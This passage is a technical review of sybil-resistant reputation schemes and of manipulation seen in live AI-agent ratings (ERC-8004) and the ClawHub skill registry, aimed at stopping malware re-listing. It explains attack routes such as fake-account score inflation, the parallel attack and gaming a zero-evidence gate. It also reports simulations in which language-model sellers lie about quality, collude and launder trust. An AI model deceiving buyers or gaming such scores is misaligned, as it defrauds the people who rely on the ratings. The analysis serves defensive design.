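Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a rule in which an endorsement counts for more when it comes from someone with a good score. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered searches with fake files. User i's rating of user j, written s_ij, is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. The algorithm divides each rating by the total of i's positive ratings:

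c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

This gives each user one unit of trust to share out, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to trust a friend a million times over. The scores, t, come from repeating one step until they stop changing:

t(k+1) = (1 − a)Cᵀt(k) + a·p

C is the table of all the c values, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The list p divides one unit of trust among a few accounts that the operators trust in advance. An account's score is the share of time a random walker would spend there if it usually followed a vouch from one account to the next, but jumped to a pre-trusted account with probability a.

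In the example, suppose T is the only pre-trusted account and a is 0.2. An account that vouches for nobody counts as trusting T, and X starts out this way. X then vouches for its 100 accounts, and they vouch for X.

| Account | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| X | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| The 100 fake accounts together | none | 0.28 |

X moves from last place to first. The wanderer used to return from X to T, but now it moves back and forth between X and the fake accounts until the next random jump. One fake account would have raised X's score as much as 100. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes the same attack on personalised PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust, using one extra account and two very strong vouches that form a loop. A chosen starting point is therefore not enough to make a rule sybil-proof.

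Dividing the ratings also discards their strength. B's vouch for X has strength 2 and T's vouch for B has strength 5, but each is its author's only vouch, so EigenTrust treats both as complete trust. If B had vouched equally for X and three other people, X would get a quarter of B's trust.

With ten pre-trusted accounts and a = 0.2, each holds at least 2% of all the trust in the network, whatever other users think of it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore warn that attackers must not control any of these accounts, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. To stop one party from bringing in thousands of accounts, they rely instead on making it harder to join.

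EigenTrust removes one advantage of whitewashing. New users start with a score of 0, and the formula turns negative ratings into 0, so a user with a bad record gains nothing from a new name. But newcomers can't earn trust if nobody downloads from them, so Kamvar and colleagues give each download a 10% chance of going to a user with a score of 0. If 110 such users offer a file and 100 of them are one attacker's accounts, the attacker gets about 9% of the downloads.

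### Maximum flow from a trusted source

Maximum flow uses the strengths that EigenTrust discards. Each vouch is a pipe whose capacity is its strength, and an account's score is the amount of water that can reach it from T. The pipe from T to B can carry five units, but the pipe from B to X can carry only two, so X scores 2. X can connect the 100 fake accounts with pipes of any size, but all the water still has to pass through B's vouch, so the fake accounts raise the count by 100 and leave the flow into X's whole cluster at 2.

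In general, the maximum flow equals the combined capacity of the narrowest set of pipes that separates the source from the target. Here that set is a single vouch, which X does not control. To get more flow, X has to win more trust from B or from someone else T's trust reaches. *Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, applies the same idea to online marketplaces, with past successful sales in place of vouches.

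In Cheng and Friedman's theory, maximum flow is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof, meaning that an account can't use fake accounts to raise its score but can use them to raise its rank. Suppose T vouches for B with strength 2 and for C with strength 1, and B vouches for C with strength 2. The flow to B is 2 and the flow to C is 3. If B withdraws its vouch for C and makes it from a second account that nobody trusts, C's flow drops to 1 and B ranks higher. Loiseau lists PathRank as meeting both standards. It scores an account by its best single chain of vouches, and any account on C's best chain already ranks at least as high as C, so B would gain nothing by moving its vouch.

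Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, call maximum flow rank-sybilproof, which the example with B and C contradicts. But they are right about the parallel attack, a weakness that matters more to a registry. Suppose that publishers with a flow score of at least 2 may list skills without review. The same two units can flow to X or to any one of the fake accounts, so each of the 101 accounts scores 2 when the registry scores it separately. X can publish malware from one account and, after the ban, publish it again from the next, which still scores 2. The re-listing stops only when B withdraws the vouch or the registry discounts it.

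### SumUp and the punishment of vouches

SumUp, by Tran and colleagues, avoids the parallel attack by counting votes for an item instead of scoring accounts one at a time. It adds an imaginary endpoint to the graph and connects each voter to it by a pipe of capacity 1, so each account gets at most one vote. The vote count is the maximum flow from a trusted vote collector through the graph to that endpoint. In the example, the votes of X's 100 accounts all have to pass through B's vouch, so at most two count.

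Tran and colleagues call a link from an honest user to an attacker's account an attack edge. If every link can carry one vote, an attacker with ten attack edges gets at most ten votes, however many accounts they open. The same limit applies to honest votes. On social networks such as YouTube and Flickr, the median user had between one and five links, so a user collecting votes through five links could never count more than five. Raising every link's limit would also admit more fake votes.

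SumUp gives links extra capacity only near the collector. The collector distributes a fixed number of tickets, Cmax, along its links. Each account keeps one ticket and passes the rest to accounts one step further away, and each ticket adds to the capacity of the links it travels along. With six tickets and two links, for example, the collector sends three tickets down each link, and the accounts at the other end each pass on two. The tickets run out after a few steps, and every link beyond that point has a capacity of 1.

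An attacker that far out gets one vote per attack edge. An attacker close to the collector can get more, but Tran and colleagues show that this is rare if attackers are placed at random in a well-connected network of n users. The expected number of fake votes per attack edge is then 1 + O(Cmax log Cmax / n). They set Cmax to about the square root of n, so in a network of a million users SumUp collects about a thousand votes and the expected excess over one fake vote per attack edge is tiny. In their simulations, SumUp collected more than 80% of the honest votes up to that limit. However, real attackers will not choose their places at random and may seek links from the collector's friends.

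SumUp handles repeat offenders by penalizing the links that vouch for them. When the collector finds that an item was malicious, SumUp adds a mark to every link that carried a vote for it. Links with more marks receive fewer tickets, and SumUp removes a link once its marks exceed five times its capacity. SumUp uses only negative feedback, because attackers could otherwise gain influence by voting honestly on items they don't care about.

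A registry could use the same method against re-listing. If B's vouch for X has a capacity of 1, it disappears after the sixth malicious skill, and X's other accounts become useless. X gets six attempts instead of a hundred, if the registry catches each one. But the link from T to B also collects marks, so honest developers who depend on B's vouches lose influence too.

### Systems in which fake accounts spend the score

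A malware author can use any account that users trust. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies a similar problem in file-sharing networks. An accounting mechanism gives users a score that rises with the work they do for others and falls with the work they receive. The owner of a fake account with a positive score can use it to get work from others, then abandon it when the score runs out.

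Seuken and Parkes prove that no such mechanism is sybil-proof if it meets four conditions:

- accounts with no connections do not affect anybody's score;
- scores do not depend on names;
- nobody can gain by misreporting their own dealings;
- a single favourable report can raise a stranger's score.

The proof replaces a real worker with a fake one. Ivy has dealt with Jo before, and Jo truthfully reports that Kim did ten hours of work for Jo. This raises Kim's score enough that Ivy agrees to work for Kim. Now Jo opens a fake account and reports that it did the same ten hours. Ivy has the same information as before, apart from the name, so Ivy has to work for the fake account too. Jo can repeat this with a new account whenever the score runs out.

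Registries are worse off in one respect. Ivy's work lowers the fake account's score, but installs of a malicious skill don't lower its publisher's score until somebody notices the theft.

As a partial remedy, Seuken and Parkes suggest recalculating each score with every possible group of up to K accounts removed in turn, and keeping the lowest result. This blocks the most profitable attacks that use K fake accounts or fewer, but a stranger then needs several favourable reports before their score rises. They give K = 2 as a useful setting where people have one internet address at home and one at work, and would find a third costly. Because GitHub accounts are free, a registry that relies on them would need a far larger K, and few honest publishers could collect enough favourable reports to earn a score.

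Seuken and Parkes (2014) show in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* that if a trusted user can pass trust on to any number of others, each receiving the full amount, there is always an attack whose return grows without limit relative to the work put in. A weaker form of transitive trust can rule out these attacks, but smaller ones remain.

Stannat and colleagues found a gap in the 2011 proof. Jo had to do real work for Ivy before Ivy would believe Jo's reports. If that work is counted as part of the attack, the attack's return is no longer unlimited. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. The impossibility result holds again if adding fake accounts does not lower the scores of existing ones, as in the parallel attack on maximum flow.

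Stannat and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack has an unlimited return. The main one is that accounts vouched for by the same account must split the score that one of them would have had alone. X's 100 accounts would then get 0.02 each, far below the registry's threshold of 2. The rule also lowers honest users' scores. If B vouches for twenty good beginners, each gets only a twentieth of what B could give to one.

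Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that no reputation system can resist sybil accounts, work without a trusted party and cover every kind of contribution at the same time. If they are right, an extension registry has an easier choice than the blockchain communities they write about, because its users already have to trust its operator.

### What the proofs leave out

The limits on fake votes depend on honest people rarely vouching for attackers. Tran and colleagues find this plausible because winning somebody's trust takes human effort. It would be much less plausible if a registry created vouches automatically. If each install counted as a vouch, every honest user who tried an attacker's calendar skill would give that attacker an attack edge. An attacker who buys an established account also gets its vouches.

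Honest people also have to vouch for one another often enough. Most ClawHub listings have no stars or comments. If vouches were equally rare, the flow from any trusted source to most honest publishers would be zero.

An honest beginner whom nobody knows would also score 0. The benefit of this newcomer penalty is that a banned publisher who returns under a new name starts no better off than a beginner. But the registry still has to decide what accounts with a score of 0 may do. If they can publish freely, so can the returning attacker, while requiring somebody to vouch for them first shuts out capable developers who have no connections.

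None of these rules depends on what a skill's files contain. B may have known X for years without reading any of X's code. If a thief steals B's password, T's trust still flows to B's account, and any malware the thief publishes there starts with B's score. A rule that resists fake accounts may even make real ones more attractive to steal.

### Vouching lists in open source

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, known for Terraform and Ghostty, released an explicit vouching system for open-source projects. Willison's *Vouch* (2026) presents it as a response to a flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests. Contributors vouch for people in GitHub comments or from the command line, and each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Contributors can also denounce people, which blocks them. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026) shows that the project had about 3,000 GitHub stars within two weeks.

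Vouch applies the theory in a simple form, though it controls who may contribute to a project rather than rating publishers on a registry. Trust starts with the project's own maintainers and extends only a step or two beyond them, so X's 100 accounts gain nothing by vouching for one another. Someone the project has denounced can open a new account, but that account cannot contribute until somebody vouches for it.

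The protection weakens if every vouched contributor may vouch for others. Douceur's argument then applies with a requirement of one vouch, so X needs only one accepted account to bring in the other 99. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can also combine their lists. Known contributors then don't have to prove themselves again, but a project that accepts ten other lists also accepts the mistakes of their most careless maintainers.

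In a *Show HN* post, the developer rosslazer described a crawler that collects every public Vouch file on GitHub and computes one weighted score per person. Vouches from repositories with many stars count for more, and rosslazer planned to let projects approve contributors automatically based on the score. The individual lists resist fake accounts because each starts from people one project has chosen. The combined score has no such starting point, and anybody can create a repository, add a Vouch file and have fake accounts star it. Unless somebody chooses the trusted repositories by hand, the score treats all accounts alike, and Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result applies.

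## Simulated attacks on proposed scoring rules

Proofs of sybil resistance show that fake accounts can gain only a limited amount, but not what an attack would cost in practice or whether the protected scores would still help anyone choose. Several studies from 2026 estimate both by simulating attacks on a scoring rule. Most of them concern AI agents that sell services, so their results apply only partly to extension registries.

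### Ranking providers by who pays them

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds scores from payments instead of vouches. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services in digital dollars and leaves a public record of each payment. Over 157 days, 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

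A provider gets a score from one buyer's point of view, through other buyers the two have in common. Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4 and is considering a translation service it has never used. Two other buyers have used both services. One paid each of them $8, and the other paid each of them $1. The three rules score the translation service as follows:

- Maximum flow uses payments as the pipes. Only $4 leaves the buyer, so the score is 4.
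- Summed flow works out each of the other buyers separately and adds the results. One can carry 4 and the other 1, so the score is 5.
- Amplified flow first multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of other buyers who have used both services. That makes $8 available, the bigger of the two can carry all of it, and the score is 8.

An attacker can create any number of fake buyer accounts and have them pay its own service. This costs only transaction fees, because the money comes back to the attacker. But a fake buyer affects a real buyer's scores only if it has also paid a provider that the real buyer uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules the attacker's score can't exceed the total it has paid to such providers, however many accounts it opens.

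The test computed scores from 90 days of payments and checked them against the following 30 days. The results cover only the 813 of 136,646 buyers who went on to pay an established provider they had not used before. The comparison includes the usual similarity rule, collaborative filtering, which counts how many buyers who share a provider with the buyer in question have also paid the candidate.

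| Rule | Puts the buyer's actual next choice at the top | Cost of top place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Similarity | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The 20% in the paper's headline is $8,259 out of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. That is 23 times the $358 that defeats the similarity rule. Both amounts are for an attacker who wants top place with every buyer. The ratio falls to 11 for a place in the top 25, out of an average of 381 candidates. A single large buyer is a cheaper target than the 20% suggests. The biggest spender paid out $12,612, and top place on that buyer's list costs $291, or 2.3% of that spending.

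The 20% is the attack's cost, which has no fixed relation to what the attacker earns. The attack would be profitable if it diverted more than a fifth of what these buyers spend in 90 days, or stole something else worth more than $8,259. Still, amplified flow makes manipulation much more expensive than the similarity rule does and predicts almost as well. Ramji and colleagues also report a 23.6% success rate for amplified flow, slightly higher than the similarity rule's, but that result uses a different weighting of payments, for which they give no attack cost.

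The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's service. An attacker who runs a good service for a few months before starting to steal gets links from honest buyers and earns money in the process.

The rules also seem to offer little protection against a return under a new name, although Ramji and colleagues don't test this. Under the rules' definitions, the fake buyers keep the links they have paid for. If somebody exposes the first service, the attacker can open a second one and have the same fake buyers pay it, at about 1.7 cents in fees per payment. The new service then gets the old one's score until the original payments are more than 90 days old. This is the parallel attack on maximum flow again, and stopping it would require blocking the fake buyers as well as the provider.

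### Trust earned on a different kind of task

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study reputation laundering between kinds of task. They call these kinds "skills", which have nothing to do with SKILL.md packages. An agent that is good at payments may be bad at phone calls, so a separate score for each kind of task is more informative than one overall score. But most agents have a short record on any one kind, and the natural remedy is to borrow evidence from related ones. With a borrowing strength of 0.1, an agent's score on phone tasks is

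(phone successes + 0.1 × notes successes) / (phone attempts + 0.1 × notes attempts)

An agent with one successful notes task and no phone attempts gets a perfect score of 0.1/0.1 = 1. More successful notes tasks don't change the score, so limiting how much easily obtained evidence an agent may collect doesn't help here.

Xia and Wang took published logs of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and added a simulated attacker with perfect results on notes tasks and no ability at phone tasks. Using notes results to help score agents on phone tasks looked reasonable on this data, because the two were strongly correlated (0.86). A router that always picked the top scorer then gave the phone tasks to the attacker. Regret, the gap in true ability between the best agent and the chosen one, rose from 0 to 0.94 out of a possible 1. An attacker who abandoned a bad record and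 returned under a new identity with eight notes results had the same effect.

Capping how much a score could borrow from an agent's results on other tasks did not help. Allowing borrowing only between tasks with correlated results also failed, because notes and phone results are correlated. The check that worked, a "zero-evidence gate", ignores an agent's results on other tasks until it has attempted the target task at least once, and it brought regret back to 0.

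The attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task, failing it, and then completing 64 notes tasks, which gives a score of 6.4/7.4, or about 0.86. Xia and Wang consider this a lot of work, but it may not be for an attacker who can automate the notes tasks. They also report that the attack fails after two or more planted failures, but they tried no more than 64 notes tasks. By the formula, two failures and 128 notes tasks give the same score.

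The paper states several other limits. The method covers only tasks whose outcome a program can check, which excludes writing or translation. It files each task under a single app. On the AppWorld data, the whole benefit of choosing agents by task was only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper does not claim that the gate makes the system sybil-resistant.

A separate simulation, in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), suggests that laundering can make a reputation score worse than none. Its attackers collude and carry trust from one topic to another. They succeeded 38% of the time under a single public EigenTrust score and 22% of the time with no trust scores. Keeping a separate EigenTrust score for each topic did no better than using no scores. The paper's proposed rule cut success to 3%, partly by slashing (confiscating an offender's stake). When only a quarter of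 the evidence was available, attacks succeeded 9% of the time with slashing and 33% without it.

Seliuchenko (2026) reports a more reassuring result in *TrustFlow*, where another topic-aware score lost at most 4 percentage points of precision under sybil, laundering and vote-ring attacks. But the test had only 50 agents, two of them malicious, so it is weak evidence of how the score would perform against an attacker with a hundred accounts.

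### Capping the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money can go to a seller on trust, instead of scoring sellers. It is meant for open markets like those where *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that fake reviews inflate agents' scores. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust from buyer to seller can carry the full amount.

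If honest agents extend two links worth $10 each to a group of swindlers, they can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at one time. When a buyer pays $5, the system reserves $5 on every link in the chain between buyer and seller. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the reserved capacity and gives the buyer a direct link to the seller worth another $5. If the buyer complains, the system permanently removes the reserved capacity. If the buyer doesn't respond before a deadline, the system releases the reserved capacity without adding a link.

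Zhang and colleagues tested this on a graph of 1,055 accounts derived from Ethereum transactions, adding up to 10,000 fake identities. They compared AgentValve with two rules that grant each identity an allowance based on its positive reviews. With 10,000 identities, the total money at risk under those rules was 10,000 times what a single identity could put at risk, while AgentValve's total stayed at the cap. This result follows from a theorem they had already proved, so the test mostly confirms that the software does what the theorem requires.

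The protection also blocks many honest payments. Even with the loosest settings tested, only half of 100 sample payments on the Ethereum graph went through, and 44 of the 100 could not have succeeded under any settings because there was too little trust between the parties. On denser artificial graphs, nearly all payments succeeded. ClawHub has few stars and comments, so it is probably more like the sparse Ethereum graph.

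In AgentValve, a new seller without connections can buy capacity from one of a few trusted accounts for a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. A swindler who whitewashes, returning under a new name, therefore pays as much as their initial capacity lets them steal. This is Friedman and Resnick's entry fee scaled to the damage the newcomer can do, so a student who needs only a small capacity pays little.

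The swindler can steal more by making honest sales first, because each satisfied buyer adds capacity. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the cap limits the loss at any one moment, not the total over time. If victims don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the swindler regains the capacity and can defraud them again.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), language models played buyers and sellers in an online shop. The sellers lied about quality when ratings were the only check on them. They lied less often when they could back a claim with a deposit that a cheated buyer could collect. Unlike a bad rating, a lost deposit also hurts a seller who is about to change names.

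### Sellers who return with a clean record

Two more simulations deal with bad records that disappear. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) is the closest to a model of re-listing. In its used-car market, 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all played by language models, trade for 50 rounds. One swindler runs up to nine of the sellers and advertises poor cars as good ones. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the swindler's identities falls below 0.3, the swindler retires that identity and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8.

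With three fake sellers, the swindler got less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, the share was between 10% and 17%, depending on which model played the buyers, and bids per round fell from about ten to six as buyers became more cautious. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the fake sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently. When Karten and colleagues prompted the buyers to compare price, description and reputation, the swindler's share fell by about 30% in a market with six fake sellers.

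We can't tell from these numbers how much the fresh identities helped the swindler. Karten and colleagues varied the number of fake sellers, the buyers' model and whether buyers saw reputations, but in every run the swindler could start again with a reputation of 0.8. A run with a lower starting reputation would have tested a newcomer penalty directly. The simulated buyers also learn a car's true quality right after the sale, whereas the victim of a password-stealing skill may not notice the theft for weeks.

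*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, which collects agents' ratings of data sources, tool servers and other agents. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so a bad record fades even if the tool keeps its name. By Cairn's formula, ten of the worst possible ratings at once lower an unrated tool's score from 0.5 to 0.18. If nobody rates the tool again, its score is back at 0.48 after twelve days. In the simulations, agents that turned bad after a good start drifted back into use this way, until new ratings lowered their scores again.

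Cairn's simulated attackers lie, collude and slander, but they don't return under new identities. Slander had almost no effect while honest raters were the majority. As the number of slanderers approached the number of honest raters, the system began to flag nearly all the honest agents. On a registry with free accounts, an attacker could easily create enough accounts to outnumber the honest raters.

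Another of their results suggests that hiding low-scoring packages could make malicious ones harder to identify. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 1.00. When agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score, F1 fell to 0.07 because nobody was collecting the evidence needed to identify the liars.

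### Free extensions

Anduin's protection depends on payments that an attacker can't get back. If a registry used installs instead of payments, a fake user could install the ten most popular skills and then the attacker's own, and so share an install with nearly every real user. This would cost nothing beyond the account. The theorem would still hold, but the sum of money that limits the attacker's score would be zero.

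A registry could apply the zero-evidence gate without payments, so that a publisher's harmless calendar skills earned no trust for its first skill that handles passwords. But Xia and Wang's scores measure whether an agent can do a task. A malicious skill can do its advertised job while copying the user's files, and its successes would count as good evidence.

A registry could adapt AgentValve's cap to limit how many people may install a new publisher's skill, or what the skill may access. A limit of 20 installs would mean at most 20 victims, but unlike a $5 payment, an install has no built-in maximum loss. One user with a cryptocurrency wallet could lose more than the other 19 together. The limit would also have to apply to everything one party publishes, or an attacker could publish the same skill from ten accounts and reach 200 people. AgentValve solves this by tracing trust back to the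 accounts that extended it, which a registry without vouches can't do.

None of these simulations models a package being listed again after removal. Li and colleagues include "post-takedown replication" among the threats to agent skills, but any simulated attackers who return do so as sellers with new names, and what they sell has no files that a scanner could compare with an earlier copy. A model of re-listing would need at least the time a registry takes to find and remove a package, the chance that its scanners recognise an altered copy, and the cost of altering it. Without those, a simulation can't show whether a registry would gain more from a better reputation score or from faster removal.

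## Measurements of ratings, stars and downloads in live systems

Simulations depend on their designers' guesses about how many ratings honest people write and how many attackers forge. Researchers have now counted both on live systems. On one public ledger of ratings for AI agents, most of the ratings seem to come from groups of accounts under common control. On ClawHub, most listings have no ratings. A registry with hardly any reviews needs more of them, and a filter for fake reviews can't help it. Asking for more reviews can't help a registry that already holds thousands of false ones.

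### A public ledger of ratings for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, where anyone can read every record and nobody can delete one. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent. Its Reputation Registry stores feedback from the agent's clients. Most of what the agents offer resembles the services sold in the simulations, but some agents provide MCP tool servers. Each identity is a transferable token, so anyone who wants to buy a good name, as in Tadelis's model, can do so openly.

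The ERC-8004 standard became more permissive as it developed. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed that an agent accepting a task should authorise the client to rate it afterwards. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that sybil accounts could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. The live version has neither rule. According to Quicknode's May 2026 guide, *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, anyone with a blockchain account can rate an agent except its owner or an approved operator, and the registry requires no deposit or minimum account age.

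Dropping the authorisation may have been reasonable, because an agent could have refused to authorise clients who seemed likely to complain, and a dishonest owner could have authorised any number of fake ones. But without it, people can also mark down a competitor they have never dealt with.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from their launch until 13 May 2026.

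| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most registrations are placeholders, and many of the placeholders have ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents did not link to any description file, so it is unclear what an honest client could have been rating.

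### What an average score is worth

A reviewer submits a number and up to two labels of their own choosing, and no rule fixes what the number means. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, and 730 of those report revenue. On Ethereum, records with the label "review" have a median of 4, but the middle half of them runs from 4 to 86, so some reviewers were evidently using a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. An agent rated 5 out of 5 would appear worse than one rated 60 out of 100. The designers left the field open so that developers could record response times or earnings as well as opinions, but this means that an average over all of an agent's records has no definite meaning.

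Even where everybody uses the same scale, one reviewer can move an agent's average to any value they choose. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one more rating of (n + 1)τ − nm changes the mean to τ. For example, raising the average of ten ratings from 80 to 90 takes one rating of 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190, and the registry accepts any number up to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its score to 0.

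An obvious repair is to cap ratings at 100. The attacker then has to add several perfect ratings:

k = ⌈n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ)⌉

Here v_max is the highest possible rating, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The ten ratings averaging 80 now need 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10 perfect ones to reach 90, and would need 30 to reach 95. An agent with a hundred ratings averaging 80 would need a hundred perfect ones to reach 90, so honest ratings do protect a score, in proportion to their number.

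Most agents have little feedback. The average rated agent had 2.0 records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. Among labels that seem to use a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each chain needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five. An attacker doesn't need several accounts, because one account can rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one account did so 1,181 times.

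The researchers recommend a median or trimmed mean, which one extreme rating cannot move far. That is sensible, but it does little against someone who can easily add many ratings. If ten honest ratings are all 80, adding ten ratings of 100 raises the median to 90, the same as the mean.

These calculations describe the most naive way to read the registry. Its built-in summary function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to include, and the specification warns against including everyone. Quicknode's own explorer of the registry counts only scores between 0 and 100 with approved labels, and gives less weight to accounts with little history. A user with a good list of reviewers would therefore be much safer, as Cheng and Friedman's theory suggests. The specification predicted that other services would emerge to rate the reviewers, but the researchers found that these did not yet exist.

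### Feedback without any sign of a transaction

Reviewers can attach a file with proof that they paid the agent or gave it a task. One study found neither kind of proof for 98.7% of feedback on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC.

An honest client might not bother to document a payment, so the researchers also checked whether Base reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test is lenient because it counts a payment to any agent. It could still miss reviewers who used a free service or paid in another currency, so it shows that the feedback is unsupported, not that all of it is false.

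Few records include a payment proof, and on Base the researchers' test for sybil accounts flagged 92.6% of those that do, the same share as among records with no evidence. The registry doesn't check the proof, so a reviewer can write anything in that field. The present design would also make checking difficult. Of 669 records on Base that cite an identifiable x402 payment, 668 point to one escrow account shared by many agents, and the payment doesn't show which agent earned the money.

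### The price of a good score

Since one perfect rating is usually enough to push a score past 90, the median cost of doing so is the transaction fee for one record, which is $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum. Agents on Base with identifiable x402 income had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack there, and a mean of $16.74.

That ratio shows that the attack is cheap, but not that it is profitable, because it compares the cost with everything an agent has earned rather than with the extra income a better score would bring, which nobody has measured. Because the median income was 70 cents, few attackers can have been after the next payment. Attackers in a registry of free extensions wouldn't be after payments either, since their money would come from what a malicious package steals. A fee of five cents, or even five dollars, would hardly deter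 someone who expects to steal a cryptocurrency wallet.

### Who wrote the ratings

A new blockchain account can't do anything until someone sends it some of the chain's currency to cover fees. To find accounts under common control, the researchers traced each reviewer's first funding back to its source, through intermediate accounts where necessary, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They followed these funding links across the three chains.

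| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for affected agents that keep some feedback | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The method could flag innocent people. If two strangers buy currency from the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, the exchange's account may be the first funder of both. The researchers excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they do not mention excluding exchanges, whose accounts often aren't contracts. An app that pays its users' first fees would create the same pattern. The flagged shares are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of money, which is an upper estimate for some kinds of abuse.

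It could also miss guilty ones, because an attacker can fund each account separately or through a smart contract. In the study's clearest case of automation, one operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

Given their behaviour, at least the largest flagged groups are unlikely to have an innocent explanation. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and nearly three quarters of the scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% were perfect scores.

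Repeated scores of 70 would be an odd way to promote an agent, though. The last row of the table also suggests that promotion doesn't explain all the flagged feedback, since removing it lowers scores on Ethereum, raises them on BSC and hardly changes them on Base. On Ethereum the flagged accounts seem to have been inflating particular agents, mostly ones with a working description and a declared service, whose median score falls by 15.9 points when the flagged feedback is removed. On Base they rated nearly everything, including empty placeholders. The researchers call this automated seeding, and its purpose is unclear. The evidence doesn't show that all the flagged feedback is reputation fraud.

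After the removal, only 3,770 of 28,592 rated agents on Base and 954 of 4,310 on BSC keep at least one record. Far more remains on Ethereum, but agents there averaged only two records each before the removal, so few of those scores can be informative. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers only Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, found that more active agents also had higher adjusted reputations. That might mean the scores carry some information, or that owners who work hard at promoting an agent generate both activity and ratings. OB-David does not present the link as strictly causal.

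Scores also don't carry over between chains. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, the correlation between their two scores was 0.05. An agent with a bad reputation on one chain can therefore leave its record behind by registering on another, although registering again on the same chain would work just as well.

### ClawHub, where most listings have no feedback

*After the Party* uses three snapshots of the ClawHub registry. The researchers crawled all of it on 22 June and 14 July 2026, and reconstructed its state on 20 March from an archived copy and the creation dates in the June data. The number of listings rose from 33,399 in the March snapshot to 65,175 in the June one. Of the skills listed in June, 26,229 were created in March, and by May the monthly rate had fallen to a fraction of that.

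In the June snapshot, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Downloads were much more common. The median listing had 515, and the top tenth of listings had 47% of the total. Hundreds of downloads without one star could mean that users rarely rate what they install, or that programs did much of the downloading. The download count is not enough to tell which.

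More than three quarters of the skills in the registry have no feedback, so a banned publisher who returns with a new account and a new skill does not stand out for lacking it. A user who refused to install anything without a star or comment would avoid the returning malware, but also most legitimate skills. The lack of feedback also weakens any score with a community component, such as the one in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, because for most skills that component would have to rely on age and download counts alone.

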